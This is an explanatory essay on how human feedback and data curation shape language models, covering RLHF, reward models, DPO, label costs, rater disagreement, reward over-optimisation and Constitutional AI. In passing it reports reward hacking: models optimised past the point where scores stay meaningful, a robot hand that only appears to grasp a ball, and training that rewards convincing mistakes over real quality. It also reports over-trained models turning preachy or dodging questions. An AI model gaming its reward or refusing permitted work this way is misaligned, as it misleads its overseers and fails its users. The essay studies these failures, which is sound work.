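# Human feedback and training-data curation in language model development: what each costs, what each does, and how to divide effort between them

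## How a language model is trained and where people come in

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token is, given some text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Data curation and human feedback both shape how the finished model behaves. In data curation, developers choose and edit the text from which the model first learns. In human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers train it further on those judgements. Developers generally do both, and nobody has established how they should divide their effort.

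Training runs in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining comes first and is usually by far the largest. Midtraining follows and uses a smaller amount of better text. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant and involves most of the human judging.

### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining takes in more text than anyone could read. Models often learn from 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, and laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much as they use. The task is to predict the next token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

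$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

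People therefore influence this stage indirectly. They pick sources, write software that removes duplicates and poor pages, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this work in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 9 trillion cleaned tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, and made a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from them. Much of the labour in curation is experimental. The team could not pretrain a full-size model to test every idea about data, so they compared options on small models with at most a billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens.

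Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then kept going, with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

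Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but different text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes more code, mathematics and instructions into general text. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained on 100 billion tokens, including instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a newer open model family, describes midtraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens. Its developers added examples of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, at this stage instead of waiting until post-training. Curating text and teaching an assistant therefore now overlap somewhat.

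Post-training still uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. Post-training accounts for about a third of one percent of the total.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Prompts paired with good answers go in, and a model that answers in the expected format comes out. The loss is the pretraining loss again, but developers count only the tokens of the answer $y$ and not those of the prompt $x$:

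$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So the model learns to write answers rather than to predict what users will ask. In the early 2020s, people wrote most of these examples by hand, and the standard recipe used about ten thousand. By 2024, the Tülu 3 recipe used around a million, and other language models had written most of them, as Lambert recounts.

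Imitation is limited because an example answer shows the model one acceptable response, token by token, but not which other responses would have been worse.

### Preference data and the reward model

In a comparison, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is best. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer opens with the Apollo program and a spacecraft's descent to the surface. Another describes how people built a special rocket, landed, walked around and came home. Almost anyone can pick the better answer, but few could write a rule that scores every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

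To train on such choices, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that people choose the higher-scoring answer more often, but not always:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of three gives 95 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

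Developers then train a reward model to produce these scores. They take a language model, usually the one that has just gone through SFT, and replace its final layer so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. For each recorded comparison, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

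which is small when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead. The result is a cheap imitation of the judges, one that can score millions of answers they never saw. It also inherits their errors and adds some of its own.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers feed the SFT model a fresh set of prompts. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges anything inside this loop. The goal is to maximise

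$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers over the prompts in the set $D$. The second is the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model the run started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

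Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty is needed. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, so without the penalty, optimisation would lead to answers whose scores are unreliable. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, whereas optimising for the score alone could reduce them to a few high-scoring ones. To go further than the penalty safely allows, developers can collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers (on-policy data) and train a new reward model.

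Developers now often skip the reward model when answers can be checked automatically. Instead, they reward the language model for a correct final answer in mathematics, or for code that passes its tests. They call this a verifiable reward.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF means running several models at once and sampling from one of them throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes most of that machinery. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective above, whose ideal solution has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They turned this around to express the score in terms of the model:

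$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between them. It cancels. What remains of the score, for the model in training, is how much more probable that model makes an answer than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

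$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

With this score in place of $r_\phi$, the reward model's loss becomes one that developers can minimise directly on the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model can degenerate.

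In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, who has used DPO on several open models, estimates that it achieves roughly 80 percent or more of the final performance with far less computing. DPO also saves engineering work, but it needs the same preference pairs as RLHF, so it does not by itself reduce the cost of human judgement.

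### InstructGPT and the case that feedback is cheap

The three-step recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022 and whose methods it then used for ChatGPT. InstructGPT is now outdated, but it is still the clearest worked example of what people do at each step. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for SFT, which used 12,725 training prompts, most of which they also wrote. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,144 prompts from customers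 and no human labels.

Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), while fine-tuning took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

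That conclusion seems right within the limits of the experiment. The preference result held among contractors who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But the computing figures leave out the contractors' pay and the staff time spent screening, instructing and supervising them. The feedback also left some of the base model's behavior unchanged. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, about the same amount when it did not, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. Most important for the division of effort, the experiment compared feedback with a larger model, not with spending the same money on better pretraining text.

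Post-training has since grown. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training, at a total computing cost of about $2.75 million. They later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which works out to about 12 percent of the GPU-hours in the main pretraining run. Little of this growth consists of people judging answers. AI judges now provide much of what is still called human feedback, and reasoning models rely heavily on automatic checks.

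### The allocation question

Developers curate trillions of tokens of training data before the model exists, then collect thousands or millions of human judgements of what it writes. Curation and feedback both take money, staff time and calendar time, so a developer has to decide how to divide its limited supply of each between them.

There is no simple rate of exchange between data curation and human feedback. Once written and tested, a filter runs over every document, so more text mainly means more computing, but every additional human judgement takes up more of a person's attention. Mistakes also take different amounts of time to correct. The main pretraining run for the larger Olmo 3 model lasted about 45 days, whereas trying a full range of DPO settings took about 18 hours. A developer who finds a fault in the pretraining text after the run must either repeat the run or try to train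 the fault away later. Developers will usually try the second option first because it is much cheaper.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training can accomplish. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples is enough for alignment, and the rest of the budget should go to pretraining. Lambert accepts that the base model sets most of the potential but rejects the word "superficial". As evidence, Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. Lambert also argues that even the milder idea that post-training only draws out abilities the model already has starts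 to fail with the heavy reinforcement learning used in current reasoning models.

Human judgement can also be used during pretraining. A reward model built from people's preferences can filter, weight or annotate the pretraining text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises this option because RLHF otherwise starts from a model that has already absorbed a great deal of undesirable material. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports better results from using feedback throughout pretraining than from adding it only in fine-tuning. However, the models given feedback throughout pretraining received it on much more text, so the result does not show how best to use a fixed number of human judgements.

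## Why collecting human feedback is slow and expensive

A developer that wants preference data usually buys it from a company that recruits and manages raters. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the RLHF textbook, describes an example purchase from start to finish. It was a small contract, worth about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks.

### One contract, and one very large collection

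The developer first has to find a vendor. Vendors can organise only a limited number of good raters, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Lambert also describes vendors repeatedly delivering what they had sold only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

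The buyer and vendor then agree on dates and on instructions, which are long documents telling raters what to prioritise and how to handle awkward cases. The buyer has to book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead. If it then realises that the comparisons would be more useful a month later, with a better model, it often can't just postpone, because the vendor has already assigned its raters.

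The labels arrive in weekly batches, which get larger towards the end of the contract. The buyer spends the first weeks reading the labels, working out what the raters misunderstood and correcting the instructions. In a lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert says that buyers throw out much of the first batches. If a buyer discards a third of a contract's labels, each usable label costs 50% more than the invoiced price. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

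Buyers sometimes pay for preference data before they are ready to use it. Lambert worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, when a team there first bought such data, on a six-week schedule. He writes in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from the newsletter Interconnects, that the team was not ready to make good use of the labels and saw no meaningful gains on its tests. The deliveries continued anyway, so in the last weeks raters were comparing answers from models the team had little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never gets used in a finished model. Buyers also find it increasingly hard to be sure that people, and not a language model, produced the data.

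Meta did the same thing on a far larger scale for its 2023 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons by raters. These arrived weekly, and Lambert counts 14 stages. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, with different instructions for each. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns and the examples about 800 tokens, so raters had a lot to read. At an assumed five minutes each, the comparisons would take about 118,000 hours, or 59 people working full time for a year.

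Meta first paid people to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning. It stopped at 27,540 and moved the effort to having people compare answers, after a close look at 180 examples suggested that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. The reward models were still becoming more accurate with each week's comparisons when collection ended, so Meta had reason to keep buying them.

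### Why labels go stale

Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards kinds of answers that its reward model has rarely seen and scores unreliably. Suppose the longer answer was better in every pair the raters judged. The reward model learns that longer is better, so the language model learns to write longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping. The existing labels can't correct this because the raters never saw an answer that was too long.

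The usual remedy is on-policy data. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of Llama 2 tuning because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar kinds of answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, also with new human comparisons in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

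The best evidence that freshness matters, apart from quantity, comes from an early Anthropic experiment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two models with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's data compared only answers from their starting model. The second model's data came in equal parts from the starting model's answers, answers that a reward model had pre-selected, and answers from RLHF models that the team updated roughly every week for five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The team acknowledges that the raters may also have improved over those weeks, so freshness might not explain the whole preference.

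Fresh labels are also harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the raters' choice 74 percent of the time on answers from the starting model, 70 percent on the pre-selected answers and 67 percent on answers from the RLHF models. As a model improves, its answers become more alike in quality, which makes them harder for both raters and reward models to rank. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched the raters on 81 percent of the pairs they marked "significantly better" but on only 55 percent of those they marked "negligibly better" or unsure, not much better than guessing.

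Using someone else's reward model doesn't solve the problem. In tests for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not help at all.

Developers can reuse old labels to some extent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes periodically retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on those whose answers the current language model would be likely to write. This beat the standard methods at summarising and at chatbot tasks without any new labels. The method requires knowing how probable each old answer was under the model that wrote it, which rules out much bought or public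 data. It also can help only if some of the old answers resemble the new ones.

Developers have to judge how often to collect new labels. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues point out that collecting them too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the language model drift toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Waiting also makes some errors harder to discover. If the reward model undervalues a good kind of answer, the language model stops producing it, so raters never get to say they like it.

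Curated pretraining text does not go out of date in this way, because nobody chose it by looking at a particular model's answers. The same is true of handwritten SFT examples, and Lambert notes that there is much less time pressure in collecting them. A developer comparing the price of preference labels with the price of curation should count the labels' short useful life as part of their cost.

### How far a fixed set of labels can take a model

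Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer keeps training a language model against a fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these to train smaller reward models, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model.

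They measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence that the RLHF penalty uses. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. There the curve was

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

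Here $\alpha$ describes how much the model gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond the peak, the model's scores from the reward model keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

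In their experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more labels gave better results and less over-optimisation. Going over the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, whereas four times as many labels helped substantially, so at least in this experiment extra computing was no substitute for extra labels. The penalty for drift did not help either. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

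Gao and colleagues also estimated what fresh labels are worth. Suppose the developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. The gain is then

$$k\,R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than before. This is surely optimistic. If every stage ran to its own peak, ten stages would give ten times the gain of one, and a hundred stages a hundred times. Gao and colleagues say themselves that the formula must break down at some number of stages.

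A later test suggests that it breaks down early. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training, again with a simulated judge, on a language model of only 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but with most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the newest, so old labels keep some value when combined with new ones.

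Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve. The paper uses the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning and measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

The most recent work asks how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$:

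$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels give no information about the rest. At most, the developer can find the best of those $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve rises extremely slowly with the number of draws.

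They then tested the prediction with a simulated judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and still fairly closely when random noise had changed a third of the labels. On that curve, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well and would put the figure at 150 million, which is still more than anyone will buy.

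This result is discouraging for collecting more labels on the same model's answers, but I would not generalize it to all human feedback. All the comparisons came from a single fixed model, so the result doesn't show how much the same number of labels would achieve if the developer spread them over successive, improving models, as Meta and Anthropic did.

### What disagreement costs

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers picked the same answer in about 63 percent of about 320 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected if both had chosen at random.

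A simple model turns agreement into accuracy. Assume that every comparison has one right answer, that two raters are each right with the same probability $p$, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.755$$

Each rater is right about three times in four. The information in one label, if either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, is

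$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.2 \text{ bits}$$

A label from a rater who was never wrong would provide one bit of information, so it takes at least five of these imperfect labels to match it.

The buyer could pay three people to judge each pair and go with the majority. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.85$$

Labelling each pair three times and taking the majority verdict triples the price and cuts the error rate from about 24.5 percent to 15 percent. The majority verdict carries about 0.39 bits of information, while single labels on three different pairs carry 0.59 bits in total for the same price, so repeated labelling is not obviously the best use of the money.

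Better raters make a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues, who screened their contractors for InstructGPT, report 72.6 percent agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. In the same model, those figures imply accuracies of about 84 and 87 percent, and 0.36 and 0.44 bits per label. A label from the second group would carry more than twice as much information as one at 63 percent agreement, though the tasks were different and some of the gap may come from easier comparisons. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80 percent agreement among people on 300 samples.

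The model's assumptions are shaky. The 63 percent figure, for example, measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may well differ in accuracy. If the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only 66 percent of the time, and each of their labels would carry less than 0.1 bits of information. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

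The assumption of a single right answer is a bigger problem. If nobody makes mistakes but 75.5 percent of people truly prefer one answer in each pair, two people picked at random will again agree 63 percent of the time. So agreement rates alone don't show whether people disagree because of mistakes or because their preferences differ. If their preferences differ, a majority vote of three people no longer identifies a right answer. It matches the larger group's preference 85 percent of the time, and the smaller group's preference is recorded as error.

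Much real disagreement seems to be of the second kind. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of Anthropic's data by hand. Where their annotators disagreed, they attributed 28 percent of cases to subjective questions, 29 percent to people caring about different things, and 37 percent to people setting different thresholds. For example, one person might want a direct answer and another a follow-up question. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well AI assistants' answers supported human agency. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

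People do not reliably repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons, but they suggest that some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent.

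A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. Casper and colleagues count this as a fundamental limitation because, when preferences differ, the score follows the majority, and collecting more labels only measures the majority's preference more precisely.

### Errors that more labels do not fix

Voting removes mistakes that raters make independently but reinforces mistakes they share. Suppose the worse of two answers is longer and looks more thorough, so each rater has only a 40 percent chance of choosing the better one. A majority of three will then be right 35 percent of the time, less often than a single rater would be.

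Lambert writes that raters share biases towards answers that flatter or agree with them, are long, use certain formatting, or open well. The biases towards length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than the others. Even so, the 2024 study of DPO found that correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Confident mistakes are harder to deal with. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test about American presidential elections, it scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. This may be partly because people wrote both answers for the test, while the reward model was trained on model-written ones.

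Casper and colleagues separate problems that better practice could solve from those that would remain under any form of RLHF. Carelessness is a problem of the first kind. Vendors often pay raters by the item, which rewards speed, and a developer can change that. A developer can also give raters more information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

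The second group includes tasks that are too hard for people to judge. In a study of summaries that Casper and colleagues describe, raters missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. The group also includes deception in a broad sense. RLHF rewards what people approve of, so when approval and real quality differ, training pushes the model towards approval. This gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model can write mistakes that are more convincing and attempt tasks that fewer raters understand.

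Asking raters to choose between two answers also causes errors. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise sees no value in them. The rater therefore values type B at 4 on average, yet picks A in 60 percent of comparisons, and a model trained on those comparisons will learn to write A. Yeh and colleagues found a simpler fault in Anthropic's data, which an extra button would fix. Raters had no way to say that both answers were bad, so they had to choose more or less arbitrarily between two harmful or two false answers.

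The curves of Gao and colleagues don't reflect these errors because their gold model is right by definition, which they name as the main limitation of their work. With human raters, a developer could collect enough labels to predict approval almost perfectly and still train the model to do the wrong thing.

### Money, calendar time and competence

Developers face three separate limits, and it helps to know which one is holding them back before they spend anything. Money is the limit when the reward model is still improving with each batch of comparisons but the developer cannot afford more. The developer can then choose comparisons more carefully or leave the easy ones to an AI judge.

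Paying double does not turn a six-week labelling contract into a three-week one, because calibration has to come before most of the labelling and raters cannot judge a new model's answers until that model exists. When labels lag behind the model, the reward model does badly on new answers even though it does well on old ones. A standing team of raters and reweighting old labels both help, but AI judges help most because they can start as soon as the new model is ready.

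When raters lack the competence to judge answers correctly, the reward model may still look excellent because the raters agree with one another and the model agrees with them. A specialist with time to check, however, finds that they are wrong. Collecting more labels, or collecting them faster, does not fix this. The developer needs raters who know the subject, better tools for checking, or an automatic test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. An AI judge that learned from the same raters is likely to repeat their mistakes. Specialists cost more and need to be booked further ahead.

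## Replacing human raters with AI judges and automatic checks

A language model can compare two answers in seconds for about a cent. Developers now use models for much of the judging that people did for InstructGPT and Llama 2, and for some tasks they use automatic checks instead of a judge. Both methods still need people, but mostly to write standards and check results rather than label answers one by one.

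### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to train a harmless assistant using a short list of written principles, called a constitution, instead of human judgements about which answers were harmful.

The researchers began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad answers. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app for it. The researchers told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the idea. They repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model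 on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critiques made no noticeable difference.

The second phase produced preference data. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model received the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers, marked A and B, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. If it gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1, the label is 75 percent for A. A reward model can learn from such a label $q$ with the loss

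$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between its scores for A and B. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a 75 percent label teaches a gap of 1.1, whereas a plain "A is better" keeps pushing the gap wider. This turned out to matter. When the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better behaviour by forcing every label into the range from 40 to 60 percent, which limits the target gap to about 0.4.

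People still made over 40 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and an AI model made the 182,831 for harmlessness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the finished models.

Those crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favored the new models, because Anthropic told the raters in this test to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The raters who produced the older training labels had no such instruction and often rewarded dodging, so the human-label models had learned a different goal from the one being tested. The result is better evidence for the more modest claim that rewriting a few principles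 is much faster than buying new labels when a developer changes its mind about what it wants. Over-training was a problem here too. Some models became preachy or told almost everyone who sent a harmful prompt that they were valued and cared for.

Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. It mostly explains why Claude, the company's model, should behave in certain ways, and sets fixed rules only for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate data that can train later versions of Claude, including material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. People write and revise the constitution, with comments from outside experts, and have to find out where the trained model departs from it.

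### AI and human labels on the same task

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested AI labels directly against human ones, which Constitutional AI had not done. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They used existing collections of human comparisons, with about 92,000 for summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, produced for the same collection. They then trained a much smaller language model against each reward model and had people judge the results.

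| What people judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Dialogue: answers rated harmless | 64% of SFT answers as baseline; 88% | 76% | 64% |

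In the harmlessness test, people rated 88 percent of answers harmless when the model had learned from AI labels, 76 percent when it had learned from human labels, and 64 percent after SFT alone. When they compared the AI-label model directly with the human-label model, they chose the AI-label model 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpfulness, so they had no clear preference.

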